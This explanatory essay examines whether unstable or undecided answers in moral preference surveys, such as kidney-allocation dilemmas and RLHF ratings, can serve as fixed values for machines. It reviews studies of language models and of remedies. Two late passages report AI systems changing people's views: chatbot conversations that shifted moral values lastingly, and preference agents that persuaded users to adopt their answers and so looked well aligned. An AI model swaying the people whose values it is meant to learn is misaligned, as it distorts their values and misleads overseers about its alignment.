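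Martinho and colleagues used data from 99 Dutch car commuters, who each said whether they supported or opposed 16 transport policies. The policies raised or lowered the annual car tax by €300, daily travel time by 20 minutes, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. The researchers chose three groups because they considered three easier to interpret, although four or more did better on a standard statistical criterion.

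In an example of the method, one policy lowers tax and travel time but causes more injuries and deaths, and another does the opposite.

| Group | Share | Preferred policy | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care about lower tax | 14% | Faster and cheaper | 3.8 |
| Want every improvement, above all fewer injuries | 65% | Safer | 4.1 |
| Care most about travel time | 22% | Faster and cheaper | 3.3 |

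The safer policy gains 0.65 × 4.1 and loses 0.14 × 3.8 and 0.22 × 3.3, so it wins by about 1.4.

To find out whether the groups make a difference, Martinho and colleagues generated 5,000 random pairs of policies and compared the three-group system's choices with those of a system that had one set of weights for everyone. The two systems chose differently on 85 pairs, or 1.7%. In the three cases that the researchers examined closely, the system with one set of weights chose the policy that saved more time, and the three-group system chose the one that was safer in some respect. The researchers acknowledge that such cases were few but argue that they show why moral uncertainty matters.

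Despite the paper's title, this machine never returns "I don't know". It adds up the groups' utilities for each policy and chooses the policy with the higher total. Each group's utility is a weighted sum of the policy's effects, so the total is too. The machine therefore makes the same choices as one with a single list of weights, averaged over the groups, much as Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights of individual voters. This helps to explain why the two systems agreed so often.

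Averaging also gives more influence to groups whose members answer consistently. A logit model gives larger weights to people who rarely waver than to people who often do, even if both care about the same things in the same proportions. A group with clear-cut answers can therefore outweigh a larger group that finds the choices difficult, although nobody decided that firm opinions should count for more.

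A machine could keep the uncertainty by reporting the groups separately. For the two policies above, it would report that groups making up about two-thirds of people favour the safer one and the rest favour the other. It could refer a case to a person whenever the groups were closely split. But this would show disagreement between people, which is different from indecision. The commuters could only support or oppose each policy, so their answers do not show whether any of them would have preferred not to choose.

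### Language models and the coin

Language models can also be used to imitate people's judgments, and they could in principle learn to decline to choose. Dickerson and colleagues gave 14 kidney dilemmas, 60 times each, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. When they added the option to flip a coin, even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it more than the other models, did so much less often than people did.

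The researchers then replaced the coin with answers that stated a reason for not choosing. Three of these correspond roughly to models described above: "Both patients deserve the kidney" to Max-U, "Neither patient deserves the kidney" to Min-U, and "Both patients are too similar" to Min-δ. A fourth was "I need more information". The language models seldom picked any of them, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

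In the main tests, each model could see its earlier answers, just as a person remembers theirs. Models flipped a coin slightly more often when the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro always did so for two pairs of patients who differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so for one such pair. The low rate of coin flips may therefore come partly from models repeating the kind of answer they have already given.

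Dickerson and colleagues next trained four smaller models to imitate people: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained the models on 30 answers from each of the 132 people in McElfresh and colleagues' second study and tested them on the remaining 10. With the coin available, training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 14B, from 45% to 66%. A simple decision tree trained on the same answers reached 64%, so the language model's general knowledge added little.

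None of the four had used the coin before training. All of them used it often afterwards, but they missed more than 75% of the cases in which a person chose the coin, and more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient.

These figures are not much better than chance. A model that ignored the patients and picked the coin at random for a quarter of the questions would miss 75% of the human coin flips. If people chose the coin 30% of the time, as in the first survey, 70% of this model's coin flips would be on questions where a person had named a patient. The trained models may have learned roughly how often people decline to choose without learning much about when they do so.

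Part of the problem is that each question described the two patients but not the respondent whose answer the models had to predict. Some people used the coin often and 26 of the 132 never used it, so one person could flip the coin for a pair of patients when another would not. Giving the models a few of a person's earlier choices did not help them recover that person's preferences, although Dickerson and colleagues tested this separately from the training.

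A newer model might choose to flip a coin as often as people do overall, but in the wrong cases. A useful test would compare the model's answers with individual people's answers on the same pairs. Researchers would also need to ask those people the same questions twice, because a model can't be expected to predict a person's coin flips more reliably than the person repeats them.

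## Whether the answers can serve as fixed preferences

The case for building people's answers into a machine rests on four premises:

1. Each person has a ranking of the options.
2. People's answers reveal their rankings, apart from random errors.
3. The rankings last from the survey until the machine acts.
4. A machine that follows people's rankings respects their values.

If all four premises are true, a machine fitted to the answers respects the values of the people who gave them. A defender can admit exceptions to each premise, since a survey does not have to be perfect to be useful. The exceptions matter most if they are common on hard questions, because designers most need people's help with those.

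### Do people have a ranking?

People clearly do have views on many questions. Even on the kidney pair that divided people most evenly, about 15 participants in the first repeated survey never changed their answer. But people will also answer questions on which they have no view, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for them in people's ratings of chatbot replies. Developers use such ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to give the kind of reply that people rate highly.

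One dataset contained 44 cases in which a person scored an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Of these, 25 were classed as non-attitudes. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

These cases do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency. A greeting also gives people much less to have a view about than a choice between two kidney patients does. When the exchange involved values, Ghafouri and colleagues mostly concluded that the rater had formed a preference on the spot, using whichever consideration came to mind.

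The best argument for treating the answers as fixed preferences is that a weak preference is still a preference. If Maria chooses Ann over Ben 75% of the time, she leans towards Ann, and a logit model can represent that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people form while answering, but object that the same percentage can have other causes. If a survey lists Ann first 75% of the time, someone who always picks the first patient will also choose Ann 75% of the time.

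Flanigan and Si make a deeper objection, that a person may hold several priorities and have no single ranking that combines them. In their model, two totals determine how the person responds to a pair of patients:

relevance = w₁|d₁| + w₂|d₂| + …

lean = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ is how far patient A leads patient B on the first feature (negative if A trails), and w₁ is the weight of that feature. If the relevance is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the relevance is high but the lean is small relative to it, the person is torn. Otherwise the person has a preference.

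Suppose Maria gives waiting time and children a weight of 0.5 each. In one pair, patient A leads by 0.8 on waiting time and trails by 0.7 on children, so the relevance is 0.75 and the lean is 0.05. In another pair, A leads by 0.1 on waiting time and the patients are otherwise equal, so the relevance and the lean are both 0.05. A logit model treats the two pairs alike because the utility gap is the same. Under the thresholds in Flanigan and Si's first simulations, Maria is torn over the first pair and indifferent about the second.

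A defender of using the answers this way can reply that a machine only needs to know which way people lean. Flanigan and Si ran simulations that partly support this. They gave simulated people random weights on five features, forced them to choose even when they were torn or indifferent, and fitted a logit model to the answers. They then measured how much utility a machine would lose by following the fitted weights instead of the true ones.

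| How undecided people chose | Average loss, as a share of the utility at stake | Largest loss on a single decision |
|---|---|---|
| By flipping a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| By the most important feature that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| By picking the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forcing people to choose did little harm on average. The largest losses come from searching for the worst possible set of candidates. Such sets might be rare, but a hospital would still have to defend its decision when one arose.

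### Does averaging remove the errors?

People's answers also depend on the order and wording of the questions, and on whether the survey offers a third option. Defenders of the second premise can reply that these effects are errors, which cancel out when a survey combines many people's answers.

This reply works for the most evenly divided kidney pair, in which Patient A received 52.9% of the answers. That split could come from people who all waver or from people with firm but opposing preferences. The response stability of 86.4% suggests it came mainly from opposing preferences, since people who all wavered at near even odds would have averaged only about 59%.

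Boerstler and colleagues argue that the instability on this pair makes it hard to be certain that A is the dominant choice. That is true of a small survey. Judging by how often individuals changed their answers, asking the same 52 people once would produce a tie or a majority for B about a third of the time. With a million respondents, the same rate of changed answers would shift the result by well under a tenth of a percentage point, so random changes of mind are a minor problem for a survey as large as the Moral Machine. A large sample cannot remove the disagreement between respondents, however, and a machine that followed the majority would give the kidney to A every time.

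Averaging can also produce the wrong majority if one side answers more consistently than the other. Suppose 55% of people favour Ann but choose her only 70% of the time, while the other 45% favour Ben and choose him 95% of the time. Ann's share of the answers will be 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 41%. Surveying more people from the same population will not correct this.

Some evidence suggests that inconsistent people differ from others in the direction of their answers. In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more inconsistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests.

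Part of this pattern may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 is unlikely to score two similar requests 15 points apart, so harsh raters tend to look consistent. The changed verdicts also do not show which verdicts were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better chatbot. But the results count against assuming that inconsistency is random and will average out.

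Averaging helps even less against an error that most respondents share. If everyone judges the trolley case Switch after judging Push, averaging a million responses will give a very precise estimate but won't remove the effect of that order. All 39.61 million decisions in the Moral Machine were forced choices, so collecting more could not show how many visitors wanted equal treatment.

Averaging many people's answers also does not help a tool that is supposed to follow one person. For example, a hospital might want software that reminds a doctor of her own priorities when she is tired. Using other people's answers to correct errors in hers would replace her priorities with theirs.

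### The limit on prediction

Suppose Maria chooses Ann over Ben 80% of the time, and nothing about the occasion indicates which she will choose. The most accurate strategy is to predict Ann every time, which will be wrong 20% of the time. More data or a better model cannot improve on this, so Maria's consistency limits how accurately a machine can predict her answers.

A machine will usually fall short of the ceiling because it has to learn which answer is her usual one. If it copies an answer she gave earlier, it will be right only when her two answers match, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. On the most divided kidney pair, the average ceiling was about 86%, but copying a single earlier answer would have matched the next one about 80% of the time.

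The ceiling assumes that the changes are unpredictable. A system that knew Maria had slept badly, or which patients she had just judged, might exceed it by predicting how tiredness and question order affect her. But a hospital presumably does not want those influences to decide who gets a kidney.

Keswani and colleagues measured how much instability affects prediction in their larger kidney survey. They trained neural networks for each person on 80% of that person's answers and tested them on the rest. They also trained one pooled model, a version of the early language model GPT-2, on half of everyone's answers. The error rate was higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people stable on both, by 0.16 with one type of individual network but only 0.05 with the pooled model.

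The pooled model did worse than the individual ones for every group, so the smaller gap does not mean that pooling protects unstable people from error. For the gap to shrink from 0.16 to 0.05, the error for the most stable people must have risen by at least 0.11. They had the most regular individual preferences, so ignoring individual differences raised their error the most. The kind of model and the amount of training data also differed, so pooling may not be the only cause.

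A higher error rate is not evidence that anyone's values changed. Suppose a machine has the exact, fixed weights of two people, one of whom gives her usual answer 96% of the time and the other 80%. Its error rates will be 4% and 20%, which is also a difference of 0.16. A wrong prediction need not be a moral mistake either. If Maria misreads a question and chooses Ben, a model's prediction of Ann is counted as an error, but it may match Maria's view better than her answer did.

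### Do preferences last?

The rise in prediction errors over time is better evidence against the third premise. Keswani and colleagues found this rise in three of four tests on the least stable group, but it was smaller in the other groups. A defender of the premise could therefore say that most people's preferences last for at least the week or so that the survey covered.

The best evidence that preferences last longer concerns general values. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people saw instructions they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI system should behave, and 92% agreed that the instructions still represented their preferences. They could edit the text, and the new version differed from the old one by an average of 57 characters.

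This result shows less than a repeated survey would. People have a reason to agree with their own words when they read them back, and they might have written something different if they had started again. Agreement on general instructions also leaves many particular choices open. Maria could say for years that children and waiting time both matter, but change her mind every week about whether two children outweigh three years of waiting. Allocating kidneys by machine requires an answer to that second question.

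People's broad values may last, but a self-driving car or an algorithm that allocates kidneys would also need the trade-offs between those values to last. Nobody has measured how those trade-offs change over the years such a machine might be in use.

### Which answer should a machine follow?

Even a complete record of someone's answers does not show which ones a machine should follow. For example, a hospital might have ten of Maria's answers about Ann and Ben, five favoring each patient.

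Her first answer is the only one that earlier questions in the survey cannot have influenced, but she may not have understood the task yet. Her latest answer is the natural choice if she has thought of a good reason to change her mind, but a poor one if she was tired or someone had been trying to persuade her. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a chatbot shifted people's moral judgments and that the effects were still present 14 to 16 days later. Only 47 people completed the follow-up, but the result suggests that persuasion can also cause lasting changes.

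Averaging Maria's answers cancels out random changes, so it is suitable if she wavers. But if she chose Ann five times, thought of an objection and then chose Ben five times, the average would wrongly make her look undecided.

Another possibility is for the machine to follow the answer she would give after careful thought. *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) reports a survey about AI systems for cars and kidney allocation. More than a quarter of participants thought it essential that the system decide "similarly to how you would with sufficient time and information", and another quarter found this very desirable.

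That answer is hard to know. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests judging outcomes by whether the person still supports them later, which it calls reflective endorsement. But Maria's later view might change too. The paper accepts that the verdict depends on when the person is asked, and that deciding how to ask already involves moral choices.

Keswani and colleagues also mention the option of following none of the answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who repeated the sacrificial dilemmas, offer a reason to take that option seriously. Their argument starts from the way philosophers test moral theories, by comparing general principles with judgments about particular cases and revising either until they agree. Two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. A person who makes one judgment this week and the other the next, with no independent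 way to tell which is right, has no good reason to trust either. A theory that depends on such judgments therefore lacks support.

They compare the problem to a disagreement between two equally competent people. When Maria disagrees with someone else, she can at least ask whether that person knows less than she does, but when her own answer has changed since last week, she usually has no grounds for thinking she was less competent on one occasion than on the other.

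The argument does not apply if people change their judgments for good reasons, but that seems to have been uncommon. Only 16% of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about at least one. These participants accounted for about 19% of the reversals. People do not always know why they changed their minds, so the true share could be higher or lower.

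One reply is that many judgments were stable, since 46% of participants reversed none of their six. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong respond that the stability we should demand depends on how serious mistakes would be, and mistakes about who lives are serious. That seems right, but their conclusion then applies only to the judgments people do reverse, and a theory could still be based on those that hardly anyone changes.

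A defender of machines that follow surveys could also reply that such a machine only has to represent people, whereas philosophers want correct judgments. An election, after all, counts everyone's vote even if some people would have voted differently a week earlier. But the comparison is limited, because voters know they are making a real decision and will be able to vote again. Someone who answers a survey about imaginary patients may not know that a hospital will use the answer for years.

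The machine may also act differently from the people it represents. Suppose Maria chooses patients like Ann over patients like Ben 55% of the time. If she made every decision herself, patients like Ben would get 45% of the kidneys in such cases. A machine that always chose the patient with the higher utility would give them none. Maria might object to a rule that always follows such a slight preference, so the fourth premise would be doubtful even if the machine had estimated her preferences perfectly.

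### Remedies and their costs

Researchers have proposed several ways to make better use of unstable or undecided answers.

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat hard questions | People have a usual answer | More sessions, from which people drop out |
| Offer a third option | People use it when they are undecided, not to save effort | Some questions stay unanswered |
| Collect reasons | People know their reasons and can express them | Someone has to interpret the reasons |
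| Give later answers more weight | Later answers are better considered | Most of the information in earlier answers |
| Show people their contradictions | People resolve them by thinking, not to look consistent | The machine may influence the values it is meant to learn |
| Leave undecided cases to a person or a lottery | The person decides better, or chance is fair | Staff time, or different outcomes for similar patients |

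Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions when they are likely to be difficult and when 80–90% stability is not enough. They think a single survey can be adequate when the answer is clear or little is at stake. Repetition helps most when people have a fairly strong preference. If Maria gives her usual answer 80% of the time, the majority of three answers will match it 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. If she gives it 60% of the time, the majority of five will match it only 68% of the time. In that case, it may be more accurate to record that she has little preference.

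Repeating the questions would take little time. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people took nine or ten seconds on average to judge a controversial pair, so asking ten such pairs four more times would add about six minutes. Bringing people back on different days is a greater burden. To limit it, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small part of a survey as a check. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking people for a judgment when they use an AI system and again once they have seen the consequences. This would be difficult for kidney allocation, because the consequences take years to appear and people judging imaginary cases never see any.

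A third option can speed up learning as well as prevent forced answers. If Maria chooses A, a model learns only that the features in A's favour outweigh the others. If she says she is undecided, it learns that the two sides nearly balance, which gives a closer estimate of the ratio of her weights. Flanigan and Si tested this in simulations where software chose each question based on earlier answers. When people were undecided fairly often, the model that used their "undecided" answers estimated the weights accurately after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 for forced answers and 0.34 when the software discarded the undecided answers. Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent helped almost no further.

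The simulated people reported their indecision according to the same model that the software used. Real people might press "undecided" to avoid the effort of choosing, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. Forced answers also did better when the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything.

Reasons can reveal things that choices leave out, such as a wish to give two groups equal shares. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words, then asking why they answered particular questions as they did, and reinterpreting their earlier answers as new priorities come up. They have not tried this with real respondents. However, in an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI system better through choices than through written instructions, and the system needed only two choices to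 predict as well as it did from the instructions. The advantage of choices was largest among people who showed Allais-type patterns, a kind of inconsistency in choices between gambles. Moral reasons may be easier to state than attitudes to risk, but the result suggests using words to supplement choices rather than replace them.

Giving later answers more weight works well when someone has really changed their mind. Suppose each of Maria's answers counts twice as much as the one before. If she chose Ann five times and then Ben five times, Ben would receive 97% of the weight. But her final answer would carry half of the weight, so if she were wavering, the result would depend heavily on her last choice. The ten answers would also provide only as much information as about three equally weighted ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that this method is suited to considered changes, while random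 changes call for methods designed to tolerate errors. A researcher therefore first has to find out why each person's answers changed.

They also suggest showing people their inconsistent answers, at least when they seem to weigh many features each time. Maria might then notice that she had misread a question, or decide that children matter more than she had thought. She might also pick one answer just to remove the contradiction. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a related study of AI agents that answer on a person's behalf, found that some participants preferred their agent's answer to their own and changed their view to match. These participants felt that the agent had helped them think or express themselves. That may be true, but an agent that persuades people to agree with it will also appear to have learned their values well.

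Many of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidneys would not have left the decision to a machine. Thirteen thought AI could be useful, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with significant human oversight. Referring a case to a doctor brings in medical knowledge that a list of features may omit, but it does not remove the instability, because a doctor might also decide differently on another day.

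A lottery avoids that problem and gives people who asked for a coin flip what they wanted. The odds need not be equal. On one of the controversial kidney pairs, 72% of answers favoured one patient. Following the majority would give the other patient no chance, while a coin flip would give him a 50% chance, ignoring the majority's preference. A lottery weighted by the answers would give him a 28% chance. That would reflect the disagreement more faithfully, but it would be hard to justify if the 28% came mostly from people who had misread the question or had no view.
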